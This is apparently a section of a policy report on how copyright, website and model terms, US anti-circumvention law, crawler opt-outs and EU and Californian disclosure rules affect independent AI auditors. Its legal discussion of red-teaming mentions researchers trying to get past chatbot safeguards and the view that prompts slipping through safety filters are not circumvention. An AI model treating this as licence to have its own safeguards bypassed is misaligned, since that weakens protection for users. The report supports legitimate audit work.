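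*Research Exceptions in Comparative Copyright* (Fiil-Flynn, Schirru and colleagues, 2022) classifies the world's copyright laws by how well they allow academics to copy and share works for mining. It finds that nearly every country has some exception that helps research, but that some recent exceptions written specifically for mining fall outside its most open category. This can happen when an exception, like Section 29A, allows copying but not sharing. The survey measures how open the laws are, not how much research each country produces, so it has no effect size to compare with Handke's.

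### Did the law cause the difference?

Timing is the most serious problem with the 2015 results. Data mining articles became much more common everywhere between 1992 and 2014, and several countries joined the "probably allowed" group near the end of that period. Their observations in that group therefore come from years when data mining was popular regardless of the law. The published models do not control for year. Income and total research output grew over time and may absorb some of the trend, but probably not all of it.

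The models also rely heavily on comparisons between countries. Handke and colleagues gave each country its own baseline using random effects, a method that assumes the unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to their copyright laws. That is a strong assumption when the United States alone could supply up to 23 of the 71 observations in the permissive group. Anything else that made American universities quick to adopt data mining would look like an effect of fair use.

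Differences in research funding could also explain why some countries publish more research on data mining. Handke and colleagues report that they lacked adequate data on targeted funding, academic culture, the age of researchers and the skills they build up with practice. Income per head is a crude substitute for any of these. The mix of fields could matter too, because a country that trains many computer scientists will publish more on data mining than one whose universities concentrate on medicine, regardless of copyright law. Dividing by all research articles corrects for the size of a country's research system but not for its mix of fields.

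Language probably explains less of the difference between countries. The search used an English phrase, and in an earlier count cited in the study, over 97% of data mining articles were in English. This favours the United States and Canada, but it also favours the UK, Ireland and Australia, which were in the restrictive groups for most or all of the period.

Handke and colleagues offer further evidence for a causal effect. If copyright holds back data mining, it should do so most where people obey it. Among countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law did publish less data mining research. Times Higher Education's *Copyright laws 'mean EU risks falling behind on data mining research'* reports that the share of such research was comparatively high in Portugal, Greece and Spain, where researchers thought enforcement unlikely.

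The study's own figures undermine this explanation. Each additional point on the rule of law scale was associated with 0.64 fewer data mining articles per thousand in countries that required consent. In the "probably allowed" group, the estimate was almost the same, at −0.64 + 0.04 = −0.60. Strict enforcement of copyright can't explain a decline in countries where copyright probably permitted the mining. More likely, countries with strong legal institutions differ in other ways, such as having older universities with more research in established fields.

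Cause and effect could also run the other way. Countries may adopt loose rules because their strong technology industries and research universities lobby for them. In a survey for Infojustice, a website on copyright and the public interest, Mike Palmedo found that 64% of people in high-income countries live under laws that let researchers copy and share works for mining, compared with 3% to 19% in the other income groups. Wealth may therefore lead to both the loose rules and the research. Handke's study adjusts for income, which deals with part of this objection. It also describes how Israel and South Korea adopted fair use after trade agreements with the United States. If US pressure led to those changes, local demand for data mining can't have been the main cause. However, South Korea's change left only three years of data.

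The better test compares a country before and after a change in its law with countries that kept theirs over the same years. *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021), the later journal version, uses "quasi-experimental" designs, which try to approximate an experiment using events that happened anyway. It again finds that data mining makes up a significantly lower share of research where the law requires consent, and it adds broadband access to the control variables. This makes the finding more credible than the 2015 averages alone. However, the articles it covers come from before 2015, so they can't show whether the EU's 2019 directive closed the gap.

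The directive would make a good test because many EU countries missed the June 2021 deadline for adopting its mining exceptions. If the exceptions matter, mining of protected texts should have grown sooner in the countries that adopted them first. A researcher would have to count studies that involved copying protected works, since a search for "data mining" would now return many studies that never needed an exception. For audits, she could count studies that test a model against protected material and record where the copies were made.

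More recent economic work mostly concerns the AI industry. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) estimates that an unrestricted mining exception could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economy by 2035, and that the present opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of this compared with compulsory licensing. Meta, which trains models on other people's works, paid for the brief. The estimates are scenarios for economic output and provide no evidence about research or audits.

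The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment published with its report, is more cautious. It records that British companies' share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to about 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. It lists copyright as a likely barrier, but also names computing power and energy costs as possible causes, and it does not quantify the effect of any reform. Similarly, in a country that produces few audits, copyright may matter less than whether anyone pays auditors or gives them access to models.

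### What American researchers say

Interviews can show how a law affects a project in ways that article counts can't. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024) reports on about 40 interviews with American scholars and library staff in autumn 2023. The Mellon Foundation funded the work for Authors Alliance, a non-profit that campaigns for broader mining rights, and many interviewees already worked on mining. The interviews therefore can't show how common each problem is, and they probably missed researchers who had given up. They are still relevant because permissive American law is supposed to explain the country's lead in research.

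Few of the reported obstacles come from the limits of fair use itself. Libraries pay publishers and database companies for access to journals and newspapers, and vendors increasingly charge again for permission to mine the same material. Librarians said this permission costs $18,000 to $30,000 per vendor per year, and some large research universities said they couldn't afford it. Some librarians advised researchers to change their topic.

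Researchers who download articles one at a time run into limits, such as 200 files in 24 hours. At that rate, an auditor who needed 10,000 news articles to test a chatbot would wait 50 days. If she went faster, the vendor might cut off her whole university. Researchers at the University of Ottawa retracted a published study of vaccine hesitancy because their mining of news articles had breached the university's licence. Howard-Sukhil also found that many libraries had negotiated good terms and that many publishers allow mining at no extra charge, so researchers' experience depends a lot on the vendor.

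Other obstacles would remain under any copyright law. One scholar bought tens of thousands of e-books, removed their copy protection under a special exemption, and spent an estimated thousand hours preparing the text for analysis. Another said a team of two or three trained assistants needed two months to annotate one volume. Text-recognition software also makes more mistakes in languages other than English, so scholars of foreign literature get poor copies even when copying is lawful.

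Where researchers can't share a collection, each of them has to bear these costs again. HathiTrust, the library group that won the 2014 case, has partly solved this problem with a research centre that lets scholars analyse more than 18 million digitised volumes, including books still in copyright. In the most open arrangement, scholars run their own software on the full text inside a secure virtual computer, and staff inspect anything a scholar wants to take out. An auditor could in principle bring a chatbot's answers into such a computer, compare them with thousands of novels, and take out only the number and length of the matches.

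Most journalists and evaluators can't use the secure computers, which are open only to people at member libraries. The collection also has little recent fiction, because libraries have been reluctant to scan it. HathiTrust announced in October 2024 that it would discontinue the research centre's services in 2026. Fair use still permits the kind of copying that made the collection possible, but someone else would have to pay to run a replacement.

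## Can contracts and technical blocks stop research the law allows?

A contract can forbid copying that copyright law permits. That is why some American libraries had to pay vendors up to $30,000 a year for data-mining rights, even though fair use already supported their copying. An auditor may face two such contracts, one with the website whose material she copies and one with the company whose model she tests. Websites can also block her software, and American law penalises some ways of getting past a block.

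### The terms of the website

Most large websites forbid automated data collection, and many also forbid users from sharing the data. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* that some platforms no longer let researchers share data even for peer review.

These terms bind only people who have accepted them. American courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but often refuse if the only notice was a link at the bottom of the page. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data, from scraping public pages while logged out. An audit team that reads a forum without an account is therefore less likely to be bound by the forum's terms than one that registers.

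A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss, which is hard when a researcher has only made a private copy. Some companies avoid this problem by setting the amount owed in advance. In November 2024 X, formerly Twitter, introduced terms that charge $15,000 per million posts to anyone who accesses more than a million in a day without permission. A platform can also act without going to court. Oh and colleagues list account suspension and loss of data access among the consequences of a breach, and these may be worse than a claim for damages for a researcher halfway through a study.

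Website operators have sued researchers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform, and accused it of scraping in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the organisation for its criticism. The case had lasted eight months, and few university laboratories could afford litigation of that length.

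### When the law voids a ban on copying

Contract override occurs when a contract takes away a freedom that a copyright exception grants. The EU's research exception and its British counterpart both prevent this. Oh and colleagues explain that a European university can therefore mine Reddit posts despite the site's terms, while a company has to obey them.

This protection only gives the researcher a defence. The website can't win damages for breach of an unenforceable term, but it can still close her account, which may leave her with no lawful access to the members' pages. Other terms remain in force, such as a rule against registering under a false identity.

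Researchers also may not break a technical lock themselves. They have to ask the authorities to make the rightholder give them access. In Britain they complain to a government minister, but this procedure excludes works that a company supplies online under agreed terms, which is how publishers supply most of what an auditor would want. The EU removed that exclusion for text and data mining for research in 2019, but left each country to design its own procedure.

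The United States has no comparable rule. Authors Alliance considers this a disadvantage for US researchers, because more than forty countries expressly protect text and data mining for research.

American researchers can instead argue that federal copyright law displaces the contract. State law governs contracts, and states may not create rights that are equivalent to copyright or that obstruct the federal copyright system. The best authority for auditors is *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, which Judge William Alsup decided in May 2024. Bright Data had scraped public posts from X and sold them. Users owned the copyright in their posts and X had only a non-exclusive licence, so X couldn't sue for infringement and relied on its terms instead. Alsup dismissed the claims, reasoning that enforcing the terms would let X exclude people from material it didn't own, including where copyright law would allow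 the copying as fair use.

The patient forum's position is much like X's, since its members also keep their copyright and grant only a licence. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York similarly refused to let the lyrics website Genius use its terms to stop Google copying lyrics that belonged to songwriters. But in 1996 another appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings from a CD-ROM. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who agree to it. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. The argument that copyright law overrides a website's terms also fails if the website complains of something other than copying, such as overloaded servers. The patient forum could say its ban protects members' privacy, and it would be more believable than a company that sells the same data to anyone who pays.

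### The terms of the model

A developer's terms can stop an auditor from asking its chatbot the questions that matter, though they usually can't stop her from copying someone else's website. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic account of this problem. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The paper compares the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere on access, programmes for researchers, protection of researchers from lawsuits, and enforcement of the rules.

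The usage policies forbade users to produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images, or to get past the model's safeguards, but an auditor has to try to produce such material to find out whether the model can. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta offered security researchers rewards and some protection from lawsuits, but these mainly covered traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

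"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withholds most details to protect the researchers. The one case it describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced scenes from films. Midjourney banned him repeatedly without refunding his fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe others' rights might face legal action. This wording could also apply to someone who was only checking for infringement.

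Longpre and colleagues also gathered impressions from fellow researchers who test models. Some chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or told only a few friends what they had found. Others thought that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programme. Longpre and colleagues concede that the sample is imperfect because it leaves out everyone who never started. The people most deterred are probably in that group, and without them nobody can say how much research the terms prevented.

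"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. The company would waive the terms that forbid the research and treat it as authorised access. A researcher might still have to justify her conduct afterwards, but the company would not be the sole judge of it. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run an open appeals process and reinstate people it had wrongly suspended.

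The proposal wouldn't permit attacks by developers' rivals or criminals, since it protects only people who follow the rules. Its weakness is that it is voluntary. A company can't promise immunity from prosecution or waive claims that belong to other people, such as the patients whose posts a model repeats.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by the same group. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal promise to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the promise's scope ambiguous.

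### Terms and promises since 2024

Davidson and colleagues repeated part of the exercise with the terms in force in November 2025 at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five companies prohibited what the researchers call platform abuse, which often included breaching safeguards and getting around bans. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. Google's were hard to collect because it spreads its rules over several documents. DeepSeek had a short, loosely organised list.

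A long list of prohibited uses can help auditors see which tests might break the terms. Anthropic forbids users to generate false or misleading medical content, so a team testing whether a chatbot invents side effects knows that the rule could apply to its work. DeepSeek and xAI had no specific category for misinformation, which leaves researchers to guess how each company would apply its general rules. Disputes go to court in Texas under xAI's terms and in Hangzhou under DeepSeek's, so a European university might have to defend itself far from home. Developers also revise their terms at irregular intervals, so a test that was acceptable when an audit began may be prohibited by the time the audit ends.

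In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, published a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if others bring claims over the authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. It is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. It removes much of the uncertainty where a developer has adopted it, so an auditor should check whether the developer has done so before relying on it.

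There is stronger evidence that companies enforce their rules with bans than with lawsuits. Southen's case is one example. In another, researchers who tried to get past chatbots' safeguards reported that Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, so they left its chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment. The same team tested models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

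When the US Copyright Office asked for evidence in 2024, supporters of legal protection for AI researchers produced no example of a developer threatening to sue one for breaking a technical lock. In the nearest case, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its chatbot to obtain the evidence. The newspaper has lawyers to defend it against such an allegation, but an academic who reads about it may well choose another topic.

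### Technical locks and American law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Fair use is not a reliable defence, because the circumvention can be unlawful even if the copying afterwards is fair. A rightholder can claim up to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, may exempt certain uses for the next three years.

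In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress made two decisions that matter to auditors, one of which widened an exemption for text and data mining. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that university researchers may bypass the digital locks on films and e-books to build a collection for mining, if they obtained the copies legally and store them securely. Previously, outside researchers could use such a collection only to collaborate or to replicate a study. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), researchers at other non-profit universities may now log in and do their own research. They may not download anything, and they may view the works only for research.

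One university could therefore hold a thousand novels and let auditors at other universities compare a chatbot's answers with the texts. This might replace some of what HathiTrust's research centre offered. However, journalists and non-profit evaluators outside universities could not use the collection.

The other decision refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The reasons, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out, are more favourable to auditors than the result. The Office considered three kinds of barrier on online AI services and thought that researchers didn't circumvent a lock in any of them:

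- An account log-in does control access, but most trial courts have held that a person who enters valid credentials has not circumvented it, even if she breaks the terms.
- A limit on the number of queries doesn't require the user to supply anything to gain access. It only requires her to refrain from sending too many.
- Safety filters and safety training don't lock anyone out, because a nearly unlimited variety of prompts pass through them, and a cleverly worded prompt goes through the same process as any other.

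The Office also doubted that users of these services access a copyrighted work, since it is unsettled whether copyright protects AI models. It concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who acknowledge that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose authors had campaigned for the exemption, welcomed this as a clarification that common testing techniques are lawful under Section 1201. But the Office based its opinion on what it called a thin record, and that opinion doesn't bind a court, so auditors have reason not to rely on it too heavily. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the Office must consult, thought some prompts could count as circumvention and supported an exemption. Breaking encryption or hacking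 a log-in system would still be risky.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act separately makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation, and lets victims sue. Companies once argued that breaking their terms of use violated the act, but a federal judge rejected this in 2020 in a case brought by academics who wanted to open fictitious accounts on job websites to test them for discrimination. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not exceed his authorisation by searching a database he was entitled to use, even though he did it for a bribe. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California said that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the act. The analytics company that did the scraping, hiQ, later accepted a $500,000 judgment against it, partly because it had broken LinkedIn's terms.

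The risk rises once a company has told the auditor to stop. The same appeals court held in 2016 that a firm broke the computer fraud law by continuing to access Facebook after a formal demand to stop. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore be unsafe under that law even if it is safe under Section 1201. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. It also may not cover audits for discrimination or copyright infringement, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes are not necessarily "security" work.

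The next three-yearly review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will re-examine (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The mining exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or broader exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

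### Who tells crawlers to stay away?

Most websites that object to AI training do so in robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, although some companies also block unwanted visitors on their networks. The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of the websites behind three AI training collections, which Longpre also led. It warned that restrictions were spreading quickly and would affect academic research as well as commercial AI. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) recounts that the audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample.

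Lawenda studied who had written websites' objections to AI training. In October 2026 he visited 3,445,751 working sites in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains and collected every signal that could express such an objection. He then compared the files with the templates of web hosts and shop platforms. He counted a file as a platform default if it matched a template that includes an objection unless the owner changes it. To check his labels, he had a language model classify 300 sites without seeing his results, and its labels matched his on 299.

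Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, objected. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform defaults produced 78% of the Czech objections and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% elsewhere. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from one shop platform, Shoptet, and without its template the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. On platforms that objected by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the objection, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on.

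These figures don't show that the crisis of 2024 has passed. The earlier audit focused mostly on the sites that supply the most text, while Lawenda counted every small shop. Objections were also 3.6 to 13 times as common on the popular sites in his count as on the rest, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 had one. An auditor is more likely to want a newspaper or a large forum than a small shop. Lawenda's count also misses blocks that leave no trace in a site's files, such as those the internet company Cloudflare applies on its network.

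### Do AI opt-outs shut out researchers?

A rule that names OpenAI's crawler doesn't apply to a university's, and the widespread Czech and Slovak signal expresses an objection only to training. An auditor who compares a chatbot's answers with a page isn't training anything, so she can fairly argue that the signal doesn't apply to her. But a rule against all crawlers covers her, and a network block may stop her software regardless of its purpose.

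The clearest harm is indirect. Common Crawl, a non-profit, collects web pages that both AI developers and academics use. Among sites that named AI crawlers in robots.txt, between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) also blocked Common Crawl's. To measure the effect on research, Lawenda drew 10,000 names at random from the Slovak domain registry. Of the working sites missing from Common Crawl's recent lists, 2.75% blocked its crawler, compared with 0.35% of those on the lists. Studies that start from Common Crawl would miss about a third of the Slovak objections. They would also lack the pages themselves, so an auditor looking there for an old forum post might not find it.

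In August 2025, Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. The block would also deprive auditors of archived copies they may need to show what a post said on a given date.

Website owners have good reasons for these restrictions. Automated visitors cost money. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. A publisher may fear that readers will get answers from a chatbot instead of visiting its site, or may want to sell a licence. A patient forum must consider its members' privacy. Few owners have any reason to keep out an academic who collects pages slowly for a study, but a small site can't easily tell her crawler from a developer's, particularly as some crawlers disguise themselves, so blocking them all is easier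 than checking each one. Auditors can help by giving their crawlers an honest name and a contact address, and by asking for permission when a site blocks them by mistake.

### The forum team's crawling and querying

If the non-profit team qualifies for the EU's research exception, it can copy the forum's open pages despite the ban on scraping, but it should collect them slowly because the forum is allowed to protect its servers. If the forum blocks the team's IP address, the team should ask for access or use the national complaints procedure rather than disguise its software. In the United States, the team would have a good argument from *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, but it should not risk its budget on that argument. It should stay logged out and stop collecting pages if the forum sends a formal demand.

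Querying the chatbot is legally safer, because a lawsuit over ordinary prompts from a valid account seems unlikely in any of these countries. But the team could lose access more easily, because the developer can close the account as early as the first day. The European ban on contract override probably wouldn't help, since it protects copying works, not a customer's right to keep using a service. The team should save every answer with its date and the model's version, in case it can't ask again.

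A safe harbour may not fit this audit either. The 2024 proposal requires researchers not to access other people's data intentionally, and to stop and delete all copies if a flaw exposes such data. That rule suits accidental discoveries, but the forum team is deliberately testing whether the chatbot will repeat patients' posts, so it should get the developer's written agreement to that specific test before sending any prompts. If the developer refuses, the team can still query the chatbot and risk losing its account, or test a model with open weights on its own computer, where nobody can suspend its access.

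## Does copyright risk make developers hide their training data?

An auditor who runs an open-weight model on her own computer can test it as often as she likes, but the weights don't come with a list of the training data. She depends on the developer for that, and most developers now publish very little about their data. One explanation is copyright. A rightholder who wants to sue needs some reason to think the developer copied her work, and a developer that names its datasets gives her one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that copyright lawsuits have rewarded opacity about training data. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also warns that compulsory disclosure may expose developers to legal claims.

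A developer can't easily remove this risk once it has copied a work. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a position paper by Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), argues that infringement is complete when someone makes the unlawful copy, so later deleting the file or filtering the model's answers may reduce the damages but not the liability. The paper assumes that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which the two California fair use rulings of 2025 did not accept. But its point about timing holds for any copy that was unlawful when it was made, and it gives a developer with a legally doubtful dataset a reason not to disclose it.

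### Books3

Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books, is the best-known example. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, published it in 2020 so that people outside OpenAI could train models on books as OpenAI did. He took the texts from Bibliotik, a website for sharing pirated e-books. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, then included Books3 in the Pile, a free collection of text for training language models.

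In February 2023 Meta's researchers named Books3 in their paper on the first LLaMA model, which listed the size and share of each source of training data. In July the authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued the company in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In their complaint, they traced the data from Meta's paper to the Pile, then to Books3, and then to Bibliotik.

Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after the complaint. The Llama 2 paper described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without naming them. Meta later admitted in court that it had used Books3 for Llama 2 as well. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the proportions of broad categories, such as general knowledge and code, but again did not list the sources.

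Books3 soon became hard to find. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got its main host to take it down. Alex Reisner, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, already had a copy. He identified about 183,000 of the books and helped make a searchable list of them, so that authors could look themselves up. This independent audit was very effective, but it would be difficult to repeat because an auditor would now need an unofficial copy of a pirated collection. In the EU, using such a copy would probably fail the lawful access condition.

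Authors later sued Nvidia, Databricks and Apple over models whose documentation mentioned Books3 or a collection that contained it. EleutherAI wrote in 2025 that lawsuits had barely changed where companies get their data but had greatly reduced what they disclose. It added that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits were the reason they couldn't publish work on data. EleutherAI published the Pile, so it is not a neutral source, but its account is more direct evidence than the sequence of events at Meta.

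That sequence is weak evidence that copyright risk made Meta disclose less. The authors' complaint came only eleven days before the Llama 2 paper, too late to explain the change by itself, although Meta's lawyers could have anticipated a lawsuit because artists and Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators earlier that year. Meta's commercial plans could also explain the change. It offered the first LLaMA to researchers and Llama 2 to businesses, and companies usually reveal less about a product than about a research project.

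### Thirteen companies compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their main models. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and 20 of them cover data, including a company's five largest sources of licensed data, the size of its training data, and whether any outsider has direct access to it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers searched public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then correct or contest their scores.

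The table shows the percentage of available points each company earned for how it acquired its data, for the properties of that data, and for the computing power it used.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | 92 | 0 | 22 |
| Writer | 58 | 40 | 100 |
| Google | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 22 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 0 |
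| Alibaba | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| Amazon | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **Average** | **31** | **15** | **26** |

Data properties had the lowest average of all the main topics in the index. The average total score also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half the indicators and made several of the others stricter, and only half as many companies submitted reports. It is harder to dismiss Meta's fall from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions.

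### Liability or competition?

Developers usually say they withhold details of their training data because competitors would copy them, not because of copyright risk. When OpenAI withheld all details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, before any book author had sued it, it cited competition and safety. The competition explanation is credible because choosing, cleaning and mixing data is a large part of what makes one model better than another.

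The index offers a rough way to compare the two. The average score for computing power, 26%, lies between the two scores for data. If copyright were the main cause of secrecy, companies should be much more open about computing power than about data, because their use of computing power doesn't expose them to copyright claims. Companies are also secretive about data they have paid for. Only IBM names the sources it licenses, although a licence is the best defence against an infringement claim. Competition or confidentiality clauses explain this secrecy better than fear of lawsuits does.

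Some evidence suggests that developers hide their training data for reasons other than copyright risk. In January 2025 Judge Chhabria refused Meta's request to black out parts of court filings about its use of pirated books. He concluded that Meta was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to keep useful information from competitors. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright litigation discourages openness about data, but they point out that it can't explain why IBM earned every point and Mistral none. They attribute most of the variation to how much each company cares about transparency.

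Some developers disclose their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases its OLMo models with the data used to train them. A consortium of Swiss public institutions released Apertus with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its data. The consortium left out websites that object to AI crawlers, and it applied a site's current objection even to pages collected years earlier. These projects show that a developer can train a competent model and disclose its data. They don't show whether OpenAI or Google is more concerned with protecting a commercial lead or avoiding copyright claims, because a publicly funded laboratory has no such lead and doesn't have billions of dollars for a claimant to pursue. This level of disclosure is also unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of open models and found that none included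 all the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Copyright risk is probably the main reason developers don't name particular sources, such as a pirate library or a forum that forbids scraping. Commercial secrecy better explains why they don't disclose how much of each source they used or how they filtered the data. An auditor asking about the patient forum needs the developer to name a source, so copyright risk is a serious obstacle for her. But making all training lawful would not by itself lead developers to publish their sources.

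### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model, including an open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form that developers must fill in, and mentions researchers as well as rightholders among those who should benefit.

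The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets.** The developer must name and link to every large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for a type of content such as text.
- **Scraped websites.** The developer must name its crawlers, give the period of collection, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A small company may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
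- **Licensed data.** The developer need only say whether it has licences and for what types of content.
- **Other private datasets.** The developer must name the main ones only if they are already publicly known.
- **User data and synthetic data.** The developer must say which of its services supplied user data, and which AI models generated training material.

The form doesn't ask for individual works or the exact mix of sources. Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission explains these gaps as a compromise to protect trade secrets.

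If every developer filled in the form properly, the audit team could often answer the forum question. A large developer that scraped ten million domains would have to list a million of them, and a forum with many years of posts would very likely be among them. A small company that scraped the same domains could stop after 1,000, and the forum would probably be missing. Even a full list would show only that the developer had used something from the forum, not which posts.

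The form also doesn't identify the forum if its posts reached the developer through Common Crawl. It treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the developer names the collection and not the websites in it. If the developer also says which edition it used, the team can look the forum up in Common Crawl's public index, though the developer may have filtered the forum out before training.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might extend this delay by presenting new models as updates of old ones. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the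 form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found five. They graded them with 242 questions about whether the information was clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable. Their *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that four passed, with Apertus scoring highest, and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing in the required form. The researchers concluded that well-funded companies could hardly call the task too difficult when small open-source teams had managed it.

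Enforcement brought many more summaries but little more detail. The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026. On its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the group gave Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The group also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, need a summary but don't seem to have one. Several are IBM's, even though IBM got a near-perfect score in the transparency index. Some of these models may have summaries that nobody has found, since the group came across a few others only by accident.

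The group's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reports that, as of 7 August 2026, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most of those that used Common Crawl had not said which edition, either. The audit team therefore can't answer its question from these summaries. This is more a failure of compliance than of the law, and the AI Office could correct it by insisting on the lists. The Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. The forum's operator could ask, but the developer may refuse because the recommendation is voluntary.

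### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to publish on their websites a "high-level summary" of the training data. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, lists twelve categories of information that the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it.

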